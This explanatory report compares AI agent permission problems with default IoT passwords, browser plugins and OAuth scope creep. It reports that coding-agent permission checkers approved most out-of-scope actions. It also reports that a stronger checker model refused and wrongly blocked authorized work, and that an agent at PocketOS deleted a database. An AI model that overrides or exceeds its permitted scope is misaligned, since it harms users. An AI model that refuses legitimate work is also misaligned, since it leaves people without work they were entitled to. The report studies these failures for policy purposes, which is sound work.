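Independent tests found much worse results. Yang and colleagues tested the checkers in three coding agents. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of authorized actions, respectively. No checker blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones, so the test gave no clear evidence that the checkers could distinguish between them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that Claude Code's auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions.

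The result probably differs from Anthropic's 89% because the commands were different. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used routine ones, such as deleting files or restarting a service, aimed at the wrong target. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, AgentBoundary, models block unauthorized actions well but often refuse authorized ones that look risky. These results are consistent if models are better at judging how dangerous an action looks than whether the user allowed it.

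Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve this. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. This happened only because the model refused to answer in the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

Stating the limits helped far more. The researchers added one statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain user and project, and then gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

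| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the first test because the checkers' answers can vary between runs. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is close to a best case because the researchers wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key. A real user has to know the relevant limits and remember to include them.

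### What more spending could fix

Companies could already fix a good deal with existing tools. Microsoft recommends that they list their agents' identities, remove broad roles and create task-specific roles within 30 to 90 days. An agent can keep a minimal role and receive temporary extra access when its work requires it. For recurring jobs, Silverlock proposes templates, such as one that lets a reconciliation agent read three tables and post to one channel. A company then needs one policy for each kind of task instead of one for each run. Someone still has to maintain the templates, and Silverlock notes that the people in charge may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. More staff would help, and companies could also pay for sandbox configuration and forms where users state their limits.

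An agent company can't add a scope that a service doesn't offer, however much it spends. It can put its own server in front of the service and give the agent narrower tools, but that server still needs the broad token, and anyone who takes over the server gets the same access. Limits on the amount and recipient of a payment are most reliable when the bank enforces them. Checks that span several services require all of them to adopt a common method.

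Turning an open-ended request into enforceable limits is still a research problem, as is blocking dangerous combinations without also blocking ordinary work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ranks the first among the hardest problems in the field. Under one proposal, the system would suggest permissions before the task begins and the user could narrow them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people may give more thought to one larger decision than to dozens of small ones. But they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. Android's installation screen also required a single decision at the start, and most people made it without reading the list of permissions.

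## Default passwords on connected devices and the laws that banned them

Long before AI agents, makers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers often shipped every unit of a model with the same username and password. Many owners never changed them, so anyone who knew the pair could log in to those owners' devices if they were reachable from the internet.

### One password for every unit

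A shared password saves the maker money. It can install identical software on a whole production run and print one manual, and its support workers can give every caller the same instructions. To give each unit its own password, the maker has to generate it, store it on the right device and print it on a matching label. Decipher, a security news site, wrote in an article on California's law that only a few manufacturers did this, partly because of the cost and partly because some weren't thinking about security.

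Buyers gave manufacturers little reason to stop using default passwords, because a hijacked camera still records and most of the damage falls on strangers. The same externality arises with AI agents.

The damage became obvious in 2016 with Mirai, a program that took over such devices and formed them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. The operator could launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack by ordering them all to flood a target with traffic until real users couldn't get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructed seven months of the botnet's history from decoy devices, victims' logs and the traffic reaching 4.7 million internet addresses.

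Devices infected with Mirai searched for others and tried to log in with pairs from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices this way in its first 20 hours and held between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November because a new version had begun to exploit a software flaw in home routers, so unique passwords would not have prevented that spike.

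On October 21, 2016, Mirai attacked Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into network addresses. The attack disrupted access to Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues had seen Mirai searching for devices to infect from 71% of the roughly 107,000 addresses that attacked Dyn, so other machines may have taken part too. They think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted the other sites incidentally, because the same operator was attacking gaming services that day and the Dyn addresses under attack were linked to Sony's PlayStation network.

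Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the devices infected by Mirai, while half of its attack targets were in the United States. Owners had little to notice because most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes a second while searching for others to infect, though the researchers consider that estimate low. Restarting a device removed the infection but left the default password in place, so Mirai could take it over again.

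Some people profited from Mirai. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) reports that Mirai's creators, Paras Jha and Josiah White, ran a company that sold DDoS protection. Jha told a friend that a customer who had rented infected devices paid for an attack on the hosting company OVH.

### From advice to law

The British government began with voluntary guidance on the security of everyday objects with an internet connection, known as the "Internet of Things" (IoT). Its Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security first appeared in March 2018 with 13 guidelines, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the code.

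ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification on the same subject in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard mirrors the code's 13 points and is also voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it, but it gave lawmakers precise wording to build on. Slides from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, match Britain's legal ban on default passwords to two numbered provisions of the standard.

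The government was dissatisfied with voluntary adoption. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*, officials considered a labelling scheme but dropped it, concluding that manufacturers would adopt even the most basic principles only if the law required them. Many manufacturers told the government they would rather face regulation than compete on security. That preference is reasonable where buyers can't judge security, because if only one manufacturer pays for unique passwords, it bears a cost that its rivals avoid.

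California had already passed Senate Bill 327, which its governor approved on September 28, 2018, and which took effect on January 1, 2020. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires the manufacturer of a connected device to equip it with "a reasonable security feature or features" suited to the device and the information it handles. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, the law accepts as reasonable either a preprogrammed password unique to each device or a step that makes the user set new credentials before first use.

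The California law falls short of a ban, because it names two solutions that count as reasonable and leaves a maker who ships something else to argue that it is reasonable too. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) includes another way to comply, which legislators added later, using a security label that meets criteria from the US standards agency NIST and involves a test, inspection or certification by a third party.

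The duty falls on manufacturers alone, including those who hire another company to build the device. Only public lawyers, from the state attorney general down to city attorneys, can enforce the law, so owners can't sue under it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted in *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law* that the law mentions no specific penalties. No enforcement case has become widely known.

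The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to products since April 29, 2024. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a set of regulations under the Act, requires that once a device leaves its factory state, its passwords be unique to that unit or chosen by the user. Unique passwords must not follow a simple sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or be guessable in other ways. The regulations don't stop users from choosing guessable passwords themselves.

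Manufacturers must meet the password requirement, and the government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists further duties for importers and retailers, such as investigating possible failures. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues after the deadline for paying. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law and, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations*, can also stop sales, order a recall or ask a court to have products forfeited.

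Enforcement has been light so far. In its delivery report for 2025/26, OPSS reports more than 100 product assessments and describes the year's work as "building evidence for future enforcement". It mentions no fines in that passage. Its published lists of enforcement actions for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 have headings for construction products and product safety, but none for connected devices.

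The British law covers only consumer products. In April 2026 the government responded to a consultation on devices sold to businesses, for which it had proposed another code of practice. techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) describes the plan. British regulation of these devices is at roughly the same stage as regulation of home cameras was in 2018.

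The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It entered into force on December 10, 2024 (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024), but its main duties don't apply until December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" and a level of security appropriate to their risks, according to Annex I as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu. Importers and distributors will have to make their own checks. Article 64 sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the security requirements. Other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive, cover compensation for victims.

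The reporting duties took effect first, on September 11, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The secure-by-default duty does not apply yet, so no one can have broken it.

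### Changes in products and changes in attacks

These laws could stop makers from shipping devices with shared passwords, and could reduce the number of devices attackers take over. There is little evidence of the first effect and even less of the second.

The best data on products comes from the DSIT study, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, just before the British law took effect. Of 33 manufacturers who answered a telephone survey, 17 (52%) already met the password rule for all their products. The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and judged 32 of them (46%) compliant or somewhat compliant. The two figures are close, but the survey reached fewer than a tenth of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list, and some refused to take part for fear of revealing that they didn't comply, so the true share may be lower.

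So about half of these makers met the rule six years after the code first recommended it. Some had probably followed the code or the ETSI standard, and others were preparing for a law Parliament had passed in 2022. The study's results don't show which makers were in which group. No comparable study covers the period after April 2024. OPSS writes that its assessments established "a clearer baseline of compliance" but doesn't give the share of products that passed, and in August 2026 the government was still asking businesses for their views for an interim review of the law (TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026)).

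Internet scans before and after each law would be better evidence, but they are hard to do properly. Researchers can easily count the devices that offer a login page. To learn which ones still accept factory passwords, they would have to try those passwords on strangers' cameras, which is a crime in many countries.

Mirai shrank from about 300,000 devices to about 100,000 by late February 2017, almost three years before any of these laws applied. The largest falls were in a few networks, including a 98.5% drop at Telefónica Colombia. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that some network operators had acted against Mirai. Deutsche Telekom used automatic updates to repair its routers, which the November version had attacked. Cameras and recorders still had the password fault, but fewer infected devices were active.

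DSIT cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that attacks on connected devices doubled between 2020 and 2021, after California's law took effect. Part of that rise may reflect a larger number of devices. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that in the first half of 2023, nearly 98% of the password guessing recorded by Kaspersky's decoys was aimed at Telnet, an old method of remote login that Mirai had also used. Attackers evidently still thought guessing Telnet passwords was worth trying, but decoys only record attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many real devices were broken into.

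One reason to expect a delay is that a ban on selling devices with shared passwords doesn't affect a camera someone installed in 2015, and people keep such devices for as long as they work. The UK law did cover unsold stock. This worried manufacturers, who told the DSIT researchers that they might have to scrap it.

Most of the devices Mirai infected were in countries that none of these laws cover. Schneier, in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*, expected such rules to benefit people everywhere. That is plausible if a maker finds it cheaper to build one version for all its markets, but a company that sells only in Brazil or Vietnam has no such reason to change.

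Attackers can also change methods. Antonakakis and colleagues called random default passwords only "a first step" and expected later attacks to exploit software flaws, as Mirai's November version already had. They also recommended automatic updates and devices that block outside connections unless the owner allows them. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* describes Mirai as the basis for many of today's botnets. The password laws are best seen as removing, or beginning to remove, one fault from new products.

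### Why this rule was easy to write

Lawmakers could describe the fault in one sentence, and anyone can check for it by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. Manufacturers can fix it by adding a label or a setup screen, and customers lose nothing because no one needs a password shared with other people's cameras. Manufacturers told the DSIT researchers that the British requirements were generally straightforward to implement. The one exception was stating how long a product would receive security updates, which depends on suppliers and future plans. Only 27% of the surveyed manufacturers had met that requirement for all their products.

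Few permission problems in agents are this simple.

| Fault | Can an outsider detect it? | Is the fix cheap? | Does the test depend on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factory password on a device | Yes, by comparing two units | Yes | No |
| Agent server that answers without a login | Yes, by connecting to it | Often | Only where a server is public on purpose |
| Working password in published code | Yes, by reading the code | Yes | No |
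| No approval step before a tool call | Yes, by using the product | Moderately | Partly, since harmless calls need no approval |
| Scope too wide for the task | The scope is visible, but the excess often isn't | Only if the service offers a narrower one | Yes |

The closest match to a default password is a server that anyone can reach without logging in. A regulator could repeat Censys's scan without knowing how the servers work internally. Fixing the problem takes more work than printing a unique password on a label, but a developer who only needs the server on one machine can have it refuse outside connections by default, as Antonakakis and colleagues recommended for cameras.

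A rule for agents would still need an exception that the password laws didn't need, because some servers are public on purpose. Lawmakers could require logins only for access to servers that can change something or that hold another service's credential, but a scanner couldn't always identify those servers. Developers would have to declare whether the rule covers their servers, and a regulator would have to check some of the declarations.

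Passwords in published code, such as those Ma and colleagues found in database servers, are as easy to find as factory passwords. Extending the British regulations to agents would not be enough, because they expressly exclude cryptographic keys and the keys that identify a program to another service. Programs mostly use such keys, so a rule for agents would have to cover them.

A simple test can't show whether a scope is too broad. Permission to send email is excessive for an agent that summarises a mailbox but necessary for one that replies to messages, and the two agents' tokens are identical. The tester has to know what the user asked for, which may change within hours.

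A regulator can still test for part of the problem by comparing the permissions a product requests with the tools it offers, and asking why a server with no tool for sending mail requests permission to send it. This comparison, which Ma and colleagues made for databases, catches permissions that no function of the product uses, but misses those that some function uses and the current task doesn't. For a general-purpose agent, these are probably the larger share of unneeded permissions.

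California's law also does not make device makers responsible for unaffiliated software that users add, or require app stores to check compliance. In an agent product, the added software is often the connector, which is where the excess access comes from.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act reaches agents

The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to agent software because it covers apps and computer programs as well as physical devices. Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) also lists components sold separately and "certain remote data processing solutions". A coding agent sold in Europe for installation on a computer should therefore fall within the Act, as should a phone app for using a personal agent.

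The rules are less clear for agents that run on the supplier's own computers. Under Article 3, remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer either designed it or is responsible for it. The cloud part of an agent's phone app seems to meet that definition. An agent that people use only through a website probably doesn't, because there is no product for the cloud service to belong to. An MCP server that a mail company runs for other companies' agents also seems to fall outside those agents' products, since someone else designed it.

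Many public MCP servers are open-source projects, and the Act applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free database connector is probably exempt, but a company that sells a product containing it must meet the Act's requirements for the whole product. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission announced guidance on remote processing and open-source software, with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance isn't binding, so courts may interpret the Act differently.

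No amendment in 2026 appears to have moved the December 11, 2027 date for the main duties. The Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the laws it amends as the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. The July announcement mentions the package and still gives the same date. Until then, European law on product security doesn't require an agent to be secure by default, although suppliers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

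The duty will also be harder to apply to agents than a password rule. Annex I ties it to the manufacturer's risk assessment and doesn't mention scopes. A supplier would have trouble calling a server secure by default if it accepts strangers' commands when first installed. But if a mail agent requests permission to send email, its supplier could answer that users expect it to do so, and a regulator would then have to argue about what the product is for. The annex also lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on a less secure default for a product tailor-made for that customer, which might include some company agents.

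According to *Important dates to have in mind*, a forum post by users of the device-software company balena, Article 69 exempts products placed on the market before December 11, 2027 from the design rules unless a later change alters their risk assessment. A camera may go years without such a change, but giving an agent the ability to send mail or sign in to websites changes its risks considerably, so its supplier could lose the exemption with the first large update after that date.

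## Browser plugins and how browser makers removed them

Browser makers removed plugins over about eight years, without any law banning them. A plugin was software from another company that a browser loaded to show content it couldn't handle itself, such as video or games. A flaw in one could give an attacker control of the computer. Browser makers first required a click before plugins ran, then blocked most of them, and finally deleted the code that loaded them.

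### Full rights for web content

In the mid-1990s, browsers could show little besides text and pictures. Netscape, an early browser maker, let other companies extend its browser through an interface called NPAPI, which rival browsers later adopted. Microsoft used its own system, ActiveX, for Internet Explorer. Both loaded native code, meaning compiled programs that run directly on the computer. These programs normally had all the user's rights, so one that played video could also open the user's documents.

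Java and Flash, the best-known plugins, ran the small programs supplied by web pages ("applets" in Java's case) in a sandbox that limited what they could do. But the plugin still had the user's rights, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could gain those rights. Microsoft describes a Java flaw from 2012 that let an applet escape the sandbox and run code with the user's rights on Windows, Mac and Linux machines.

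In return, people got features that browsers would not offer for years. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) credits plugins with bringing video and audio to the web on a large scale. *Caught in the Game* (2023) links the rise of independent game makers to Flash's tools for people who couldn't program and its easily shared file format. Denmark's national digital ID needed Java, and companies ran internal sites on plugins. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla Adding Much Needed Opt-In Option for Firefox Plugins* said over 99% of internet users had Flash.

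Most of the infections affected website visitors. Kaspersky's *The life and death of Adobe Flash* explains that once someone had installed Flash, its programs ran automatically as a page loaded. Mozilla's *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (2013) reports that attackers had planted exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks, on legitimate websites without the owners' knowledge. Those sites often didn't need the plugin. Badly designed plugins were also the leading cause of crashes in Firefox, which gave browser makers a reason to act even if they cared little about infections.

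### What attackers exploited

Java was the main target at first. Attacks on it made up between a third and a half of all those that Microsoft's security software blocked from July 2010 to June 2011, according to eWeek's *Cyber Attackers Successfully Exploiting Java Flaw in Outdated Software*. Many of the 27.5 million blocked Java attacks used flaws that had been patched at least a year earlier, so part of the problem was that users hadn't installed the patches.

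Flash then took Java's place. In some quarters of 2014, Java made up almost half of the plugin objects that Microsoft detected on malicious pages in Internet Explorer 11. By the last quarter of 2015, Java's share was negligible and Flash's was 99.2%. These are shares of a total, so Flash's would have risen as Java's fell even if attackers had used Flash no more than before.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) counted the campaigns of 86 organised hacking groups between 2008 and early 2020. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited a software flaw, 68 (41.9%) used one in Microsoft Office, 35 (21.6%) one in Flash and only four (2.5%) one in Java's runtime software. The percentages overlap because the study counts every product a flaw affects. Flash ranks second among the programs people run on their own computers. The groups relied heavily on emails with malicious attachments, a method that suits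 Office better than Java.

### From warnings to removal

The earliest limit was a warning at installation. Internet Explorer asked users whether to install an ActiveX control, and from 2004 on Windows XP it asked only after the user clicked a bar at the top of the page. Both designs left the decision to users who wanted to see the page, as Android's installation screens later left it to users who wanted the app.

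Google instead put Flash in a sandbox. The standard version of Chrome began running its built-in copy this way on Windows in March 2011, and Google moved Flash to a stronger sandbox in 2012. An attacker then needed more than a flaw in Flash to take over the computer.

Mozilla turned to click-to-play, which keeps a plugin off until the user clicks to start it on that page, so a hidden exploit on a hacked news site can't run just because someone opens the page. Mozilla's *Click-to-Play Plugins, Blocklist-Style* (2012) describes the first stage, which began in October 2012 with plugins on Mozilla's list of vulnerable software. In January 2013 Mozilla announced it would extend the rule to every plugin except the current version of Flash.

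The permission was still broader than some users needed. A Danish user commented on Mozilla's announcement that he wanted Java only on the sites that required it for his national ID, not on sites where he wanted Flash. A Mozilla employee replied that the company very much wanted to let users allow one plugin on one site, but he had no release date. Business users had the opposite complaint. One warned that companies would switch off Mozilla's blocking completely if they couldn't exempt their own sites, and a software developer asked how his installer could override the feature.

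Restrictions on outdated software required less of users. From January 2014, Java's default settings required browser applets to carry a digital signature, which identifies the publisher but doesn't limit what the applet can do. That September, Internet Explorer began blocking old versions of Java and prompting users to update. Microsoft considers changes like these the most likely reason for the sharp drop in malicious Java. People were also using Java less, which probably explains some of the drop.

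Google had announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop NPAPI altogether. It started blocking plugins by default in January 2014, with temporary exemptions for the most popular, and expected to finish by the end of that year. That took nine months longer than planned. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, set out the final schedule:

- In January 2015, Chrome would end the exemptions.
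- In April 2015, it would turn NPAPI off by default but let businesses and advanced users turn it back on.
- In September 2015, it would remove NPAPI permanently.

Microsoft's Edge browser launched in July 2015 without NPAPI, according to VentureBeat's *Mozilla Firefox will drop support for NPAPI plugins*. Mozilla announced in *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015) that Firefox would end NPAPI support by the end of 2016, but it again exempted Flash because so many sites still used it.

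Browser makers removed Flash more slowly than other plugins. Fortune (2016) reported in August that Chrome would block more than 90% of the web's Flash from September and make HTML5, the open standard that replaced Flash, the default by December. On July 25, 2017, Adobe, which owned Flash, announced that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020. Chrome then planned to turn Flash off by default in July 2019 (Slashdot's *End of Flash*). The major browsers removed it in January 2021.

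### Whether Flash was already dying

Judging by usage figures, developers had already abandoned Flash by the time browser makers removed it. In 2014, about 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* gives 17% for July 2017, and by early 2018 the figure was under 8%.

But distributors had also helped cause the decline. Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, so developers who wanted to reach iPhone users had to build without it. *Steve Jobs’ Flash manifesto* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) lists the reasons given by Jobs, Apple's chief executive, including security, crashes and battery life. Jobs also wrote that Apple couldn't let another company decide when Apple's improvements reached developers. Adobe said Apple was protecting its App Store, which Jobs denied in his letter, quoted in MacRumors' *Steve Jobs Posts 'Thoughts on Flash'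 Open Letter* (2010). Apple could have had both motives, since a plugin that ran games on the web competed with the games in its store.

Chrome's own blocking also began before Google reported the 17% figure, so the decline doesn't show what would have happened without the blocking. Google's figures for NPAPI plugins are more useful because they start in the month Google announced the plugins' removal. They give the share of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a month.

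| Plugin | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Facebook | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Use of Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash, declined slowly. About one in nine Chrome users still launched it in a month when Google confirmed the removal dates, but Chrome removed it anyway. Use of Unity and Google Earth fell much faster, though the table doesn't show how much of that was due to Google's announcement and how much to changes their makers were already planning.

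Websites also kept their Flash files after users could no longer run them. Lim, Kwon and Kim (2023), in *A Longitudinal Study of Vulnerable Client-side Resources and Web Developers’ Updating Behaviors*, checked the front pages of a fixed list of popular sites every week for four years. They found Flash on 9,880 sites in early 2018, 4,218 in December 2020 and 3,195 in February 2022, a decline of roughly 2% a month both before and after the shutdown. If browsers had waited for every site to drop Flash, people would have gone on running an unsupported plugin. Among the sites that still used Flash, the share with a risky setting that lets Flash files from other websites control the page rose from 21% to 30%.

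Flash was already in decline when distributors removed it, but largely because they had earlier refused or restricted it. Removing it protected people from sites that would otherwise have kept using it.

### Why the browser makers could do it

A few companies decided what nearly every browser would load. Quigley (2015), in *Firefox/NPAPI/Flash discussion for UDS*, recalled that contributors to Ubuntu, a version of Linux, hadn't believed it had enough influence alone to change how much people used Flash. A large company also risked losing users by moving first. When Chrome dropped NPAPI on Linux ahead of other systems, a user wrote in *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April* (2014) that switching to Firefox was better than running two browsers. Once Chrome, Edge and Firefox had all committed to similar plans, the threat of users switching mattered much less.

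Lim and colleagues found that, as of May 2023, only one of the ten leading desktop browsers, made by the Chinese company Qihoo 360, still ran Flash, and only in its Mac version. The browser sent users to a website that offered a customised Flash player.

Users also lost little, because browsers could by then do most of what plugins did. Mozilla had added video, advanced graphics and clipboard access to Firefox as open standards. Adobe made the same point in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*, where it also promised security fixes until Flash was retired and named Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as partners in the plan. *Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* (2016) observes that browsers became more capable as plugins faded and now have a broad attack surface. But the browser maker could fix flaws in the built-in features through its own updates.

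Developers had two years between Google's announcement about NPAPI and its final removal, and almost three and a half years for Flash. That was long enough for businesses to replace most internal systems, and the temporary override covered some of the rest. Time alone would probably not have been enough, since Lim and colleagues found that sites took 531 days on average to replace vulnerable versions of JavaScript libraries (packages of ready-made web code). The largest wave of updates happened mainly because WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, installed new versions automatically.

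### Extensions, the unfinished part

Browsers still run extensions, which are small add-on programs such as ad blockers and password managers. A Chrome extension runs inside the browser and normally can't open files elsewhere on the computer, but it can read and alter web pages, including those people now use for mail and banking.

Firefox's older extensions had the user's full rights. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Felt and colleagues (2010) found that 22 of 25 popular ones needed less access. Chrome instead made developers declare permissions, which it showed to users at installation. Heule and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* that more than 71% of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions could leak a user's data from any site. Some of that access was necessary, since an ad blocker has to work on every site. But a tool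 that compares prices at one shop can request the same permission, and the user has to accept it to get the tool.

Google responded with Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions, including their permissions. Google published a draft in 2018, began accepting extensions that followed the new rules in 2021, and finished disabling those built on the old rules in 2025.

1. An extension can no longer download program code after installation, so the code that Google reviews in its store is the code that runs.
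2. Most extensions can no longer intercept each web request and decide whether to block it. They give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome applies them.
3. Developers can more easily ask for access to a site when the user needs it instead of at installation.

Google's security argument relies mainly on the first two. A blocker that works from a list doesn't have to see which pages a person visits, and a developer can't pass review with harmless code and then replace it with something else.

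Critics answered that Google sells advertising and had weakened the software that blocks it. Chrome limits the number of rules, and a list of rules can't express every decision a program could make. Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, released a less capable "Lite" version for the new system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a malicious extension can still watch web requests, even if it can't block them. This is a strong objection to Google's privacy claim, because an extension can still request access to every site. Google's argument about code review is stronger than its privacy claim.

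The loss to ad blocking seems smaller than critics feared. Google raised the limits on rules after early complaints. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared old and new versions of several blockers and found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. The comparison is weaker evidence of how well blockers will cope when websites invent new ways around them. Firefox kept the older method of blocking, so users who want it can switch.

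### Who could do the same for agents

Companies that make popular AI applications, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are in a similar position to browser makers because they decide which integrations their applications load. Any of them could refuse to load servers that hold another service's key but don't check who is calling, as Chrome stopped loading NPAPI plugins. They would have less control than browser makers, though, because the Model Context Protocol is open and anyone can write an application that uses it. A coding agent can also often reach a service without the protocol, as the agent at PocketOS did when it deleted the database.

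A service that holds the accounts has more control in one respect. Google issues every Gmail token, so it could withdraw the full-mailbox scope from every host at once. That would not affect an agent that signs in through the website with a saved password, and keeping such agents out is a separate problem.

Safer substitutes exist for some kinds of broad access. A mail summariser can use a read-only token, a reporting tool can use a database account that can't delete anything, and a web server can require a login under the protocol's existing rules. In these cases, the host makers are in roughly the same position as Google in 2013. They could block the broad version by default, exempt the most widely used products for a time and publish the date the exemptions end.

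Agents that handle open-ended requests do not yet have a replacement for broad access, as HTML5 was for plugins. Strict sandboxes make coding agents fail more often, and systems that derive permissions from the task still either need every service to take part or make too many mistakes. Host makers also have less incentive to remove broad access than browser makers had to remove plugins. Plugins crashed browsers and were losing users when Google removed them, while an over-broad token normally causes the host no visible trouble, and the use of tools that can take actions is rising. A host maker that cut off broad access today would remove features its customers use, and a rival could offer them the next day.

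## OAuth permissions that grew too broad and the reviews that cut them back

Browser makers could drop plugins because browsers had come to do most of what plugins did. An online service that holds people's accounts usually wants outside apps to keep accessing them, so it has to decide how much each app may see and for how long. Facebook, Google and GitHub all started with broad permissions and spent years narrowing them.

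### How scopes grow

Scope creep is the build-up of access beyond what an app needs, and it happens in three ways.

A service may offer only a broad scope. A mail program that connects to Gmail through IMAP, an older standard for reading mail, has to request the full-mailbox scope. Google tells developers who don't need to delete mail permanently that they may have to rebuild their app on its newer interface, which offers narrower scopes.

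An app may also request more access than it uses. A tool that only sends newsletters needs just the `gmail.send` scope, but its developer can request `gmail.modify`, which also lets the tool read every message in the mailbox.

An app can also keep a permission after the user no longer needs it. If someone lets a quiz see their Facebook photos, takes the quiz once and forgets about it, the permission stays in place unless they or Facebook withdraw it.

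### Facebook and the friends who never agreed

In April 2010 Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, the interface through which outside apps request users' data. A person installing an app saw a screen listing what it wanted. If they agreed, the app could also collect data about their friends, who had not installed it and received no request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of friends' data that apps could get this way, including photos, work history and religious views. (Facebook settled the case, so no court tested the allegations, though many of them quote its internal documents.)

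Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, away from the main privacy settings, and very few people used it. Developers had to tick a box accepting Facebook's rules. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check whether the policy followed those rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had already accused Facebook of deceiving users about this sharing. A settlement that became final in August 2012 barred Facebook from misrepresenting who could see people's data and required a privacy programme, but the sharing continued. A year later Facebook decided internally to end it, reasoning in one document that "Users should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. In September 2013 it audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than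 450 million data requests in 30 days, about 33 for each monthly user. An employee wrote, "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason."

At one point in 2013, Facebook also considered cutting off data access for apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising and asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

On April 30, 2014, Facebook announced a second version of the Graph API, which no longer gave apps access to data about users' friends. New apps had to use it immediately, but existing apps could keep the old version for a year. Facebook also began reviewing apps before launch if they requested certain kinds of data.

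The grace period made old apps valuable. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had one, which made him an appealing partner for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2019) against the firm. On June 4, 2014, five weeks after Facebook announced that it would end apps' access to friends' data, his company agreed to harvest that data for Cambridge Analytica's affiliate, SCL Elections. That summer, they paid people in the United States a few dollars each to take surveys and connect their Facebook accounts.

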